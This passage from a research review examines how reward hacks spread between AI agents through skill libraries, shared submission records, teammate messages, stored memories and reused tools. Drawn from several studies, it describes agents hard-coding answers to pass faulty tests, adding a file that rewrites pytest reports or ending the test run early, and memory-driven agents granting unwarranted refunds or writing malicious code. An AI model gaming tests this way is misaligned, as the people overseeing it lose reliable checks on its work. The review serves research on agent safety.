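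Song and Wei call the larger effect "skill shadowing", meaning that one skill hides another. In a task about counting coins in a video game, for example, the agent opened a skill for extracting video frames in all 26 runs and never used the helpful one. The share of runs that used only helpful skills fell from 88% to 53%, but only about a quarter of that fall came from runs that opened an unhelpful skill. The rest came from runs that opened no skill.

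*What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a critical review, points out that the 21-point loss comes from cases selected because skills helped in them, so it doesn't estimate the typical loss from a larger library. There is more evidence that agents tend to leave skills unopened. *Skill-Use* (2026) reports this in libraries of only 10 to 30 skills, and Liu, Chen and Zhang found it in much larger ones in *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026). They kept the right skills installed for 82 SkillsBench tasks and added up to 1,000 irrelevant ones. The share of the right skills that agents opened (recall) fell from 73.6% to 27.4%, and the share of runs in which they opened no skills rose from 9.3% to 51.6%.

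When the models only had to choose skills from the same list of more than 1,000, they still picked 73.9% of the right ones. They overlooked skills mainly when they had to choose while working on the task. Most of the loss disappeared when the researchers replaced the irrelevant descriptions with meaningless text of about the same length, so the length of the list was not the main cause.

An agent that still does well on tasks may have stopped using its library. On a subset of 37 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's recall fell from 81.3% to 30.9% with 1,000 irrelevant skills in the library, but its chance of solving a task at least once in three runs hardly changed (64.9% and 62.2%).

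These figures do not apply to systems that put every skill into the context, as Shang and colleagues' ungated agent does. In such systems, the skills an agent doesn't need still affect it. *EconSkills* (2026) describes tests of web agents on 360 tasks involving live economic data. The agent succeeded on 28.1% of tasks with no skills, 28.3% with five retrieved skills, and 11.4% with all 50 skills in its context.

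### How often agents reuse their own skills

Most of these experiments used skills that people had written or published. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that write their own. It has 100 tasks in each of five fields, such as law and finance, ordered to give the agent chances to apply earlier lessons. After each task, the agent receives feedback and can create or revise skills.

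Guan and colleagues compared three conditions, using two models in three of the fields. Agents that started afresh on each task averaged 0.469 out of 1. Agents that kept their earlier work and feedback in context, but had no library, averaged 0.585. Agents that kept the same history and also maintained a library averaged 0.582. The library helped somewhat on tasks that required an exact answer, while context alone was usually better on open-ended ones.

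The near tie means that the library added little to what the agents could already learn from their history. That history raised scores considerably, and it could also carry shortcuts into later tasks. In healthcare, GPT-5.3-Codex's score on exact-answer tasks rose from 0.321 to 0.857 both with and without a library, possibly because the agent learned the answer format that the grader required.

GPT-4o, a much older model, accumulated more skills than GPT-5.3-Codex but used them less often. Guan and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's tendency to save a narrow skill for each task, whereas GPT-5.3-Codex combined related experience into reusable procedures. The number of skills in a library is therefore a poor guide to how much an agent reuses past work in later tasks.

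Earlier systems for mathematics reused even less of what they stored. In *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024), Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si examined LEGO-Prover, which stores lemmas (small proven statements) for use in later proofs. Of the more than 20,000 lemmas it had learned, only one appeared word for word in two solutions. When they stopped it from sharing lemmas between problems, it solved one fewer of the 12 problems they tested. They also examined TroVE, which writes Python functions for mathematics questions, and found three successful reuses in 3,201 questions. A follow-up, *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), again found no evidence that LEGO-Prover reused lemmas directly. Both systems ran on models that are now very old. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also suspect that TroVE's questions were too varied to share many functions.

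Recent AI-written mathematics has more structure, but much of it is still used only once. *Lean Census* (2026) covers libraries written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. In two AI-generated libraries, at least half of the text belongs to items that the library uses exactly once, compared with 31% in Mathlib, a large reference library. Most of these items form chains, in which each lemma supports only the next. Lean checks every proof, so a false lemma can't enter a chain, but a faulty skill can enter a skill library with weaker checks. A fault at the bottom of a chain would then affect everything above it, as in the sales example, but not the rest of the library.

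Reuse is more valuable when later tasks build on earlier ones. In Minecraft, players need wooden tools to make stone ones, stone tools to make iron ones, and iron tools to mine diamonds. Voyager's library made little difference at the wooden and stone stages. It cut the average number of prompting rounds for iron tools from 29 to 21, and one of three runs with the library reached diamond tools, while none did without it.

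Wang, Yan and colleagues found a similar benefit on sets of three closely related app tasks. After they trained a model to use a skill library, it completed all three tasks in 60.7% of sets with the library and 54.8% without it. It also needed about a quarter fewer steps. In this test, the model received only skills from the same set of tasks, so it didn't have to search a large library. When it did have to search, the best search method reached 60.1% and the worst 56.0%.

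### What weak reuse means for bad skills

A skill can spread a shortcut only if an agent opens it, calls it or distils from it, so low reuse limits the influence of bad skills as well as good ones. These reuse experiments measure how often skills in general get a chance to influence a later task. They don't measure this separately for bad skills, because none of them involved planting a shortcut and tracking it.

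There is little reason to expect agents to avoid bad skills when they choose from names and descriptions. `load_sales` is described as loading all of a month's sales, so an agent looking for such a function has no reason to pass it over. Agents may even be more likely to choose skills with broad descriptions. In the *Skill-Use* tests, the rare wrong choices mainly involved skills whose descriptions were broad and overlapping.

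An agent can also use a few skills heavily even when average reuse is low. An agent that prepares the same shop's accounts every week may call `load_sales` each time, even if it ignores hundreds of other skills.

Methods that increase reuse would also give bad skills more chances to be used. One method is to choose the skills in a separate step before the agent starts work. With 1,000 irrelevant skills installed, this raised the chance that GLM-5 would solve a task at least once in three runs from 42.7% to 58.5%. Another is to let the agent try the task and then rewrite the skills it found to fit that task. When Liu, Ji and colleagues did this with Claude Opus 4.6, the share of runs that opened a skill rose from 44% to 72%, and the pass rate rose from 40.1% to 48.2%. The rewriting can merge several skills into one, so it can also carry a fault from an old skill into a new one.

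Training can encourage reuse directly. Wang, Yan and colleagues trained their model on pairs of related tasks. If the model used a function from the first task to succeed on the second, it received a bonus point for the second task. If it had also succeeded on the first task, it received a bonus point for that task too. AppWorld's tests determined success. If an evaluator with an exploitable flaw replaced those tests, a function that exploited the flaw in both tasks would earn both bonuses.

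## Do agents copy a shortcut once a check has accepted it?

Three studies from the autumn of 2026 tested directly whether agents copy another agent's shortcut. In each, agents working on programming tasks saw a cheat and were usually told that a check had accepted it. Some models copied it nearly every time, and others never did. The agents saw the cheats in shared records, example solutions and chat messages rather than in a skill library. The studies therefore measure how agents respond to an accepted shortcut, but not how often a skill library would show them one.

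### A faulty test and a rule against cheating

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, each with its hypotheses, sample size and analysis fixed before it began. The experiments used 20,111 agents, a total that includes every model session that submitted work and counts an agent again in each round. Most sessions ran on gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model.

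The tasks came from ImpossibleBench, a set of programming problems in which each test file contains one wrong expected value, so every correct program fails one test. The instructions told agents not to change or bypass the tests and not to write special cases for test inputs. An agent that couldn't complete the task as specified had to write "ABORT" and explain why. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the faulty test, or report the test. An agent could cheat by making the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong value for that input. The grader accepted any submission that passed the visible tests, so it accepted cheats and rejected correct programs.

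Working alone, gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then formed teams of four or sixteen agents, which worked for three rounds. Each agent could open a file with the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in this file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The gap between 94% and 4% probably overstates the effect of seeing the cheat, because the teams produced their own records. A problem that tempts one agent to cheat is likely to tempt its teammates too. A later experiment avoided this difficulty by planting the cheats:

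| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

For all three models, most of the increase came with the first cheat.

The 44% in the first row is far above the 7% for agents working alone, probably because of one sentence in the instructions. In the first round of the team experiment, when the record was still empty, 133 of 408 agents (33%) cheated. Vaid traced this to the sentence, which said that code that passes the visible tests is accepted. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when given the sentence, while team agents with an empty record cheated in 4 of 68 without it.

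Every OpenAI model in the study cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, and so did two small open models. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model, never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so it had noticed the problem and could have exploited it.

In one comparison, agents copied 48 of 84 cheats written by other agents but only 11 of 84 written by the experimenters. A library that an agent fills for itself contains agent-written cheats, the kind that agents copied more often. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code instead of pasting existing code, so a search for duplicated text would have missed the spread.

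### When the earlier cheat is the agent's own

An agent with a personal library mostly sees its own past work. To approximate this, Vaid showed agents the same accepted cheat either as a teammate's submission or as their own earlier attempt. All 84 agents copied the teammate's cheat, and 72 of 84 (86%) copied the one presented as their own.

Unlike the agents in that test, the models in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) had made the earlier attempts themselves. They played ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing puzzle, with everything from the earlier games kept in context. A hidden file contained the answer, and opening it counted as a hack. Three models found the file in at least some of their 20 runs, often after several games, and two others never opened it. Once a model had opened the file, it almost always opened it again in later games.

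Roth and colleagues call this behaviour "addictive", but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the earlier hack. In runs that already contained a hack, the model was also more inclined to hack or had been luckier in its search. After the first hack, the model knew where to look, and a stored skill would preserve that knowledge for a new session.

### What carries over to a new problem

A cheat is easiest to copy on the problem it was written for. But a skill library influences other tasks, and Vaid's results on those are mixed.

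In the first of two transfer experiments, agents solved one problem with either an accepted cheat or an empty record in view. They then solved a second problem in the same conversation, all with an empty record. On the second problem, 70% of the agents that had seen the cheat broke the rule, compared with 32% of the others. The agents that had seen the cheat still had it in context, along with the first problem and their own work on it, so the result applies most directly to agents that keep their full history.

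In the second experiment, the first agent wrote notes, and a fresh agent solved the new problem using only those notes. The fresh agents cheated in 39% of cases when the notes came from an agent that had seen the cheat, and in 32% when they came from one that hadn't. This difference was much smaller than in the first experiment, and with 168 agents in each condition, it could be due to chance.

Notes resemble the text that a library stores after distillation, so this result is evidence against the idea that written skills easily turn an accepted cheat into a habit. The notes may have had so little effect because the fresh agents read about the cheat and declined to use it, which would suggest that written skills don't spread cheats well. But the notes may instead have left the cheat out. The evidence would then be weaker, because a system that asks a model to write down what made an attempt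 succeed might pass the cheat on more often.

In Vaid's network experiment, cheating also spread in some cases but not others. The experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents, and each network included one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Every agent worked on one problem for five rounds and saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, with no labels showing which submissions had passed. On the first problem, when the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of ordinary agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

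On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Judging by the number of agents, this problem seems to have run in its own four networks over four rounds, with different agents from those on the first problem. They saw a planted cheat, and none of them copied it. A visible cheat therefore doesn't spread on every problem, even with the same model, instructions and network size, but two problems are too few to show which outcome is more typical.

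### Accepted solutions from other tasks

Hu and colleagues tested something closer to retrieval from a library, because their agents read solutions to other tasks. Those solutions came from two of the small models that the researchers had trained to hack. For this version of the training, they first gave the models tens of thousands of synthetic documents about ways to cheat pytest, all of which treated such cheating as misaligned. After ordinary instruction training, they trained the models on the leaky evaluator with instructions that did not mention hacking. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B learned mainly to submit a configuration file that changes pytest's reports, and Gemma-3-12B learned mainly to end the test run early.

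These two models supplied examples to fourteen target models that had not gone through this training. Each target's instructions described a team with a "shared library" of solutions that had passed the automatic grader, and contained no rule against cheating. The target then saw three, five or ten of the source's passing solutions, all from other tasks, and attempted each of 163 problems once. The table shows the percentage of each target's submissions that were confirmed reward hacks.

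| Target model | 3 examples from Qwen (reporting file) | 10 examples from Qwen (reporting file) | 10 examples from Gemma (early exit) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5 | 84.9 | 18.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1 | 76.5 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2 | 40.9 | 15.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1 | 17.4 | 12.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

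A small model's hacks could therefore spread to much more capable models. The target models produced almost no hacks when the source model had only read the documents or only practised with the leaky evaluator.

Hu and colleagues suggest that some targets had low rates because they couldn't recognise or implement the hack, which may apply to several of the open-weight models. GPT-5.5 is a strong programmer, so lack of skill is a less likely reason for its 0.4% rate. But Hu and colleagues don't count hard-coded answers, the main kind of cheat in Vaid's experiments, as confirmed hacks, so the figures don't show that GPT-5.5 avoided every shortcut.

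The developers' models also rank in opposite order in the two studies. In Vaid's experiments, OpenAI's models copied cheats and Claude Opus 5.5 refused. In this study, Claude Opus 4.7 copied the most and GPT-5.5 hardly copied at all. The model versions, the hacks and the instructions all differed, so neither result reliably predicts what another model from the same company would do.

### Why a reusable-looking file spreads better

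Most of the models that copied hacks copied the reporting file much more often than the early exit, although either can get a wrong answer past pytest on almost any task. Hu and colleagues attribute this partly to the form of the code. Software projects often contain configuration files for their tests, so the reporting file looks like infrastructure that a new solution should include. Gemma's solutions usually contained only the exit command, so a model looking for help with a different problem had no apparent reason to borrow from them.

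This comparison also involves two different source models, which could explain some of the gap. But the exit hack spread much further after its appearance changed. In one experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro agents passed solutions along a chain, and later agents put the exit command inside otherwise normal code, with comments justifying it. Qwen3-235B's hack rate was 15.6% with ten examples from Gemma and 87.1% with ten from the end of the chain. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rates were 14.7% and 83.2%.

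A skill library routinely does some of this repackaging when a model tidies the code and describes its purpose. If form matters as much as these results suggest, storing a hack as a skill could make other agents more willing to copy it.

### Test feedback, shared memory and written plans

In the experiments with examples from other tasks, targets made one attempt and received no feedback. Hu and colleagues also let targets revise failed solutions for up to eight rounds. The targets saw pytest's error messages, and the source's examples stayed in the conversation. With ten examples from the Qwen source, GPT-5.5 produced a hack on 24.9% of the problems it had initially failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so on 19.2% and Claude Opus 5 on 44.4%.

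These percentages aren't directly comparable with the one-attempt rates, because they cover only problems on which the first submission failed and count a problem if any later submission was a hack. Claude Opus 4.7's rate was only 17.9%, probably because it had already passed many of the problems by hacking on its first attempt. Still, a model that ignores a shortcut at first may use it after an honest solution fails. Agents such as Voyager retry after failures, so testing only their first response to a bad skill could make the skill look harmless.

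In another experiment, examples accumulated over twelve rounds. In each round, a source and a target independently solved the same new task, and a shared memory recorded both submissions and whether they had passed. The target could consult the memory in later rounds. With the Qwen source, hacks made up 28.7% of Claude Opus 4.7's submissions, 16.0% of Qwen3-235B's, 14.0% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, 11.1% of Claude Opus 5's and none of GPT-5.5's.

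Most of these rates are well below those with ten hand-picked passing examples. The memory was empty in the first round, and later it also contained failed attempts and the target's own work, which probably diluted the hacks. Of Hu and colleagues' experiments, this one most resembles a library that grows with use, although it had no admission gate.

A hack can also spread without any code to imitate. Hu and colleagues had the source models write plans in ordinary language for the target models to implement. About 68% of the Qwen source's plans included an instruction to create a reporting file. With one plan and one attempt, every target produced some hacks. Hacking rates usually rose when the target could retry and the planner could revise the plan after each failure.

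| Target model | Ten code examples, one attempt | One plan, one attempt | Revised plans, up to 16 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 16.0% | 40.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.0% | 12.9% | 37.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 13.3% | 19.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 6.4% | 10.4% |

With an honest planner, no target hacked more than 1% of the problems, even with repeated attempts. The hacks therefore came from the plans and not just from the pressure of failing tests.

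Two models that never copied the hack from code examples readily followed it when a plan told them to use it. A plan tells the programming model exactly what to do, so a weaker model doesn't have to work out which part of an example made it pass. But code examples influenced Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro far more than plans did. Nearly all the hacking plans from the Qwen source said openly that they aimed to get around the tests, which may have made them easier to recognise and reject. Written skills, like plans, tell a model what to do, so a model that resists bad code examples may still follow bad instructions.

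### A teammate's confession

Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, tested whether a message alone is enough. They put 1,260 agents, running on seven models, into teams of three and added a scripted fourth member to each team. Each agent had a different coding task, so it could not copy a teammate's solution. One test in each task contradicted the specification. The instructions told each agent that it had already failed three times and forbade editing the test file, but did not explicitly forbid hard-coding an answer.

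After every agent had run its tests once, the scripted teammate did one of three things, assigned at random. It said that it had hard-coded the expected value and that everyone did so with such tests, said that it had left the faulty test failing and explained this in its report, or stayed silent.

| Model | Teammate reports honestly | Teammate is silent | Teammate admits cheating |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
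| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 45.0% | 78.3% | 98.3% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 73.3% | 78.3% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 73.3% | 83.3% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 98.3% | 100.0% | 98.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All seven models | 55.7% | 62.9% | 66.2% |

The confession had a small overall effect, partly because several models would have acted the same way without it. GPT-5.6 Sol usually wrote the expected answer into its code before the teammate sent the message, which it never read. The two Claude models read the confession in more than 90% of cases and still didn't cheat. The teammate's messages influenced DeepSeek most clearly, and the honest message changed its behavior more than the confession did.

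When explaining themselves, agents that cheated were also more likely to describe cheating as normal or common if they had read the confession (13.7%) than if the teammate was silent (3.4%). Some called cheating "the team norm", although they had heard about it from only one teammate.

The experiment found no clear evidence that cheating spread between the ordinary agents. Only 60 of the 1,260 posted anything in the chat. Among DeepSeek agents whose teammates did post, 30 of the 46 that read a post cheated (65%), compared with 15 of the 25 that didn't read one (60%). These samples are too small to establish an effect or rule one out. The lack of posts may have limited the spread, but a library that automatically stores successful attempts doesn't depend on agents choosing to share them.

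### Permission or method?

An accepted cheat could influence an agent in two ways. The agent may treat the acceptance as permission, a sign that the rule against cheating doesn't matter in practice. It may also learn a method from the cheat, which shows it code that passes when honest code fails. Vaid considers both explanations and favours the first. Four conditions from different experiments with gpt-5.6-luna help to tell them apart.

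| | No cheat to copy | A teammate's cheat in view |
|---|---:|---:|
| No information about acceptance | 4 of 68 cheated (6%) | 54 of 84 (64%) |
| Told that code passing the tests is accepted | 30 of 68 (44%) | 81 of 84 (96%), with the cheat marked as accepted |

The conditions were not all part of one experiment, so the differences are only approximate. The left-hand column is strong evidence that official approval matters, because these agents had no cheat to learn from. The top row is strong evidence that something else matters too. In other tests, most agents copied even a cheat that the record marked as rejected. But a teammate's cheat can also suggest that cheating is normal, so the top row doesn't measure only the effect of learning the method.

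Vaid also found signs in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B, one of the open models, that it tre
 an accepted cheat as permission. A probe, a simple detector trained on a model's internal activity, placed the model on a scale from working alone (0) to having explicit permission to cheat (1). The average reading was 0.49 for an accepted cheat and 0.35 for the same cheat without labels. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this evidence is weaker than the behavioural results.

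Permission also matters when the agent has no technique to learn. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models choose suppliers for a company under a rule that required environmental certification. Certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much. Every model already knew how to pick a cheaper supplier, yet information about other agents, such as whether they had paid a fine or escaped an audit, led to large failures to comply, as did managers' demands to save money. News that another agent escaped an audit is partly information about the risk of a penalty, so these results don't isolate the effect of approval either.

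The experiments by Hu and colleagues give stronger evidence that examples spread hacks by showing models how to do them. In one test, they gave two Gemini models five honest examples each and saw no confirmed hacks, although the instructions didn't forbid cheating. The models began to hack when they saw the relevant code. Altering pytest's reports is a specialised trick that a model might not think of by itself, whereas hard-coding one answer takes little expertise.

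A third influence is seeing honest work fail, which can lead agents to cheat even if they have seen neither an approved shortcut nor a method for cheating. When Vaid showed agents six honest teammates whose code had failed the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none in teams of the same size with an empty record. The agents could see from the failures that honest work wouldn't pass. A library that stored failed attempts as warnings could also lead agents to cheat if its verifier were faulty.

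A hacked skill's presence in the library implies that a check approved it, so an agent can take the shortcut to be allowed. The skill's code or instructions also show the agent how to carry it out. Rewording the skill's description might weaken the impression of approval, but the agent would still have the method.

### How a record of submissions differs from a skill library

Vaid's most dramatic figures come from a setting that favours copying, because the cheat applied to the agent's own problem and no correct solution could pass. In an ordinary library, bad skills usually compete with honest ones. Hu and colleagues tested a version of this by giving a model four candidate solutions, one from a hacking source, and asking it to write a final answer. When at least one of the other three candidates had also passed the leaky evaluator, each of the fourteen models delivered hacks less than 1%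 of the time. When none had, Gemini 3.1 Pro delivered the kind of hack found in the Qwen source in 34.5% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 23.1%. Agents are therefore most likely to copy a hacked skill where the library has no honest alternative, which is also where weak checks let in the largest share of hacks.

The cheats were also easy to find. Vaid's record was a single file in the agent's working directory, and Hu and colleagues put the examples directly in the prompt. Agents with skill libraries often leave relevant skills unopened, and Li notes that searching a flat list of skills often becomes less reliable at around a hundred entries. So a copying rate of 94% among agents that saw a cheat would mean a much lower rate across all tasks.

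Other differences could make the problem worse in a library. A record lists both accepted and rejected work, while a library with an admission gate contains only what passed. Vaid's record also showed only the previous round, but a skill can stay available for months.

Finally, a record shows the code, so a cautious model can recognise a cheat and refuse to copy it, as Claude Opus 5.5 did. But an agent that calls a stored function may see only its name and description, so it could run a function like `load_sales` without seeing the cheat in its code.

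## What happens when agents reuse their own memories and tools?

An agent that builds its own store of memories and tools can go wrong even without copying a teammate's cheat. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" to mean unintended, harmful changes caused by an agent's own efforts to improve. They looked for such changes in an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow. The experiments on memory and tools are the ones relevant to skill libraries, because the model's weights stayed fixed and only the store changed.

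### Memories of what earned good ratings

For the main memory experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases set in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case paired a new request with records of past actions and the feedback they had received. The researchers put the records into the model's context in the format of AgentNet, a system that saves successful and failed attempts and retrieves the relevant ones for each new task. They tested seven models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which were among the strongest at the time. A language model and a human judged the responses.

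In more than 60% of cases, these leading models repeated what had succeeded in the past, even though it went against the interests of the user or the business. In one medical case, the user had been shot, and the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. The average rate across models was 72%. A prompt telling the models to treat memories only as reference lowered the rate but did not eliminate the problem. Without the records, no model gave an unsafe response to any case.

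The contrast with zero is strong evidence that the records caused the behaviour. But Shao and colleagues wrote the records themselves, so that past success would conflict with the right response. An agent's memory from ordinary work would also contain cases in which the right response earned the good rating. The 60% therefore measures how easily misleading records sway a model and doesn't show how often an agent's memory becomes misleading.

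Shao and colleagues call this failure "deployment-time reward hacking". The name fits if the customer's rating is the verifier. A refund pleases a customer whether or not the business owes one, so a skill like "offer a refund when a customer complains" would keep passing that check.

An earlier paper, *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024), showed that a model can learn to game a task from its own past attempts. When models could reflect on their rewards and try again, they falsified a checklist in up to 97% of runs, although they almost never did so in single attempts. Those reflections stayed in one context window and disappeared when the run ended.

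Shao and colleagues also let an agent's memory grow by itself. The agent, which ran on the open-weight model Qwen2.5-72B, served simulated customers for 100 rounds, and the researchers tested it on ten requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable at first, then collapsed suddenly at round 60. In the logs, the researchers found that the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. After that, it associated refunds with high ratings.

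If that explanation is right, a single well-rated record was enough to change the agent's later behaviour, much as the first accepted cheat caused most of the damage in Vaid's experiments. But the explanation comes from reading the run's logs. A direct test would repeat the 100 rounds without that refund. Each point also has only ten test requests, so the measured rate moves in steps of ten percentage points, which makes any change look abrupt.

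### When the memories themselves are harmless

A memory can also make an agent less safe even when none of its records contains a trick. Shao and colleagues tested this with SE-Agent, a coding agent that distils strategies from its past attempts, much like a library of written skills. They ran it on Qwen3-Coder-480B for three rounds of SWE-Bench Verified, a set of ordinary software repairs, then asked it to write malicious programs with the distilled strategies in its context. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and it produced the harmful code for 20.6% of requests, up from 0.6%.

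The agent had no strategies in its context in the first test, so the longer prompt might have caused some of the change. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) controlled for prompt length. Its agents built up memories from only harmless web and household tasks, then received harmful requests. In the control condition, extra instructions of the same length replaced the memories. The table shows how often each agent carried out harmful requests in a web browser.

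| Model | No memories | Memories of harmless tasks | Longer instructions, no memories |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The longer instructions had little effect, so the content of the memories must account for most of the increase. Retrieving more memories at once made the agents even less safe.

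To find out why, Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which memories had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In most of them, the agent had followed either steps that were harmless in the original task, such as lighting something in a kitchen, or a general routine for getting things done. The memories described how to act but not when to stop. In other cases, which made up 39% of the total for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on household tasks, the memories only helped the agent format its output correctly. Without them, the agent had been safe because it failed to carry out the request.

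These results make it harder to test whether a shortcut has spread. If agents with a suspect skill misbehave more than agents with an empty library, the shortcut may be the cause, or having any stored procedure may make the model more likely to act. A better comparison would give the second group a skill of similar length for the same task, but without the shortcut.

### Tools made for one job and reused in another

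For tools, Shao and colleagues used 25 pairs of tasks, each built around a different kind of security weakness. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as unpacking an archive (a single file that bundles others) into a given folder. The agent could write a tool for this and keep it. The second task was similar but more sensitive, such as unpacking an archive that might contain a file with the path `../etc/passwd`. The two dots lead out of the chosen folder, so a tool that unpacks every file to its listed path could overwrite files elsewhere on the computer.

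Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether the agent handled the second task safely. If the agent didn't, Gemini also judged whether the stored tool was itself unsafe or the agent had used a safe tool unsafely, usually by leaving out a security check between steps.

| Model | Unsafe tool | Unsafe use of a sound tool | All unsafe runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 48% | 28% | 76% |
| Qwen3-235B | 48% | 20% | 68% |
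| GPT-4o mini | 32% | 36% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28% | 40% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28% | 40% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36% | 24% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32% | 28% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24% | 32% | 56% |
| Average | 34.5% | 31.0% | 65.5% |

With 25 cases per model, each case accounts for four percentage points, so the differences between models are small. The split between the two causes matters more, because inspecting tools before storing them could at best prevent about half of the unsafe runs. In the other half, the tool was sound and the agent made its mistake later.

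These failures are vulnerabilities, not reward hacks. The unpacking tool did unpack the first archive, and it passed without exploiting the grading. The experiment is still relevant because a hacked skill could carry over to later tasks in the same way.

Shao and colleagues also wrote five further cases by hand, one of which comes closer to a shortcut. In it, an agent wrote a tool to find personal information in customer data, using a fixed list of details such as names and phone numbers. When the agent later used the tool on medical data, it missed ages and postal codes, which together can identify a patient. The list was adequate for the first task, but the tool was described as a general detector of personal information even though it could find only the details on its list.

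The results don't include agents that faced the second task without a stored tool. Some of them would probably have written unsafe code from scratch, so 65.5% likely overstates the harm that reuse adds.

Asking agents to write secure tools may not solve the problem. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) reports that agents writing guardrail tools, which are programs for detecting security risks, often left weaknesses in them even when instructed not to. The agents focused on whether a tool could detect the risk and neglected whether the tool itself was secure.

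### How much do errors in a memory cost?

Shao and colleagues compared agents with and without a memory, while Xiong and colleagues compared a memory that contains errors with a corrected version of it. Xiong and colleagues call agents' tendency to imitate retrieved records "experience-following", and it can spread good work as well as bad.

Their clearest measurement comes from the driving agent. For each new situation, the agent retrieved the most similar past situation and the path it had planned there. In the corrected version of the experiment, the agent received the same past situation, but with the correct path in place of its own. The cost of errors at any point *t* in the run is then

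G(*t*) = S_correct(*t*) − S_stored(*t*),

where S_correct is the success rate with corrected records and S_stored is the rate with the agent's own records. Both versions retrieve the same situations, so a poor choice of example can't explain the gap.

A gap appeared almost immediately and kept growing, both when the agent stored every attempt and when a language model chose which attempts to store. Accumulating errors would produce this pattern, since a bad record leads to a bad path, which then becomes another bad record. By the end, the agent that stored everything succeeded on 32.5% of driving tasks, compared with 40.5% for an agent that kept only its 180 starting examples. The agent that answered questions about hospital records also did worse when it stored everything (13.0% against 16.9%), but the one that identified network attacks did about equally well either way.

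When the driving agent stored only attempts that were close to the correct path, the gap shrank. After about 2,000 tasks, the agent did slightly better with its own records than with the corrected ones. So G(*t*) doesn't measure errors alone. An agent may find its own successful attempt easier to follow than a perfect answer, which can hide the harm from the errors that remain.

The errors in this experiment were inaccurate paths, which a strict check could reject because the correct path was known. A shortcut would be harder to remove from the memory because it has already passed the check the agent relies on.

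### Errors that become new rules

An error can affect an agent's later behaviour without appearing in any later skill. *More Memory, Worse Agents*, by Wang and colleagues, distinguishes this from error reproduction, in which the error reappears in a newly written rule.

Wang and colleagues break the process down into three probabilities, for a single occasion on which a model writes a new rule:

- *q* is the probability that the model works from at least one record of an attempt made with a bad rule in context.
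- α is the probability that the new rule is bad, given such a record.
- η is the probability that the new rule enters the store, given that it is bad and came from such a record.

The probability that all three things happen is *q*αη. If half of the occasions involve such a record, 40% of the resulting rules are bad and the store accepts half of those, the probability is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%. This doesn't mean bad rules multiply, or even that the old rule caused the new one. If 40% of new rules were also bad without such a record, exposure to a bad rule would have added nothing.

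To test whether bad rules lead to more bad rules in practice, Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as bad if agents' success rate on held-out tasks was at least five percentage points lower when they retrieved it. In most of the six settings, rules with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves. The largest difference was 55 percentage points, for Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks.

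This association could arise even if the rules gave good advice. Agents may retrieve certain rules mainly on hard tasks, where they fail more often anyway. An earlier rule and a later rule for the same hard kind of task would then both be flagged. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also don't report group sizes, which readers would need to judge how reliable the differences are.

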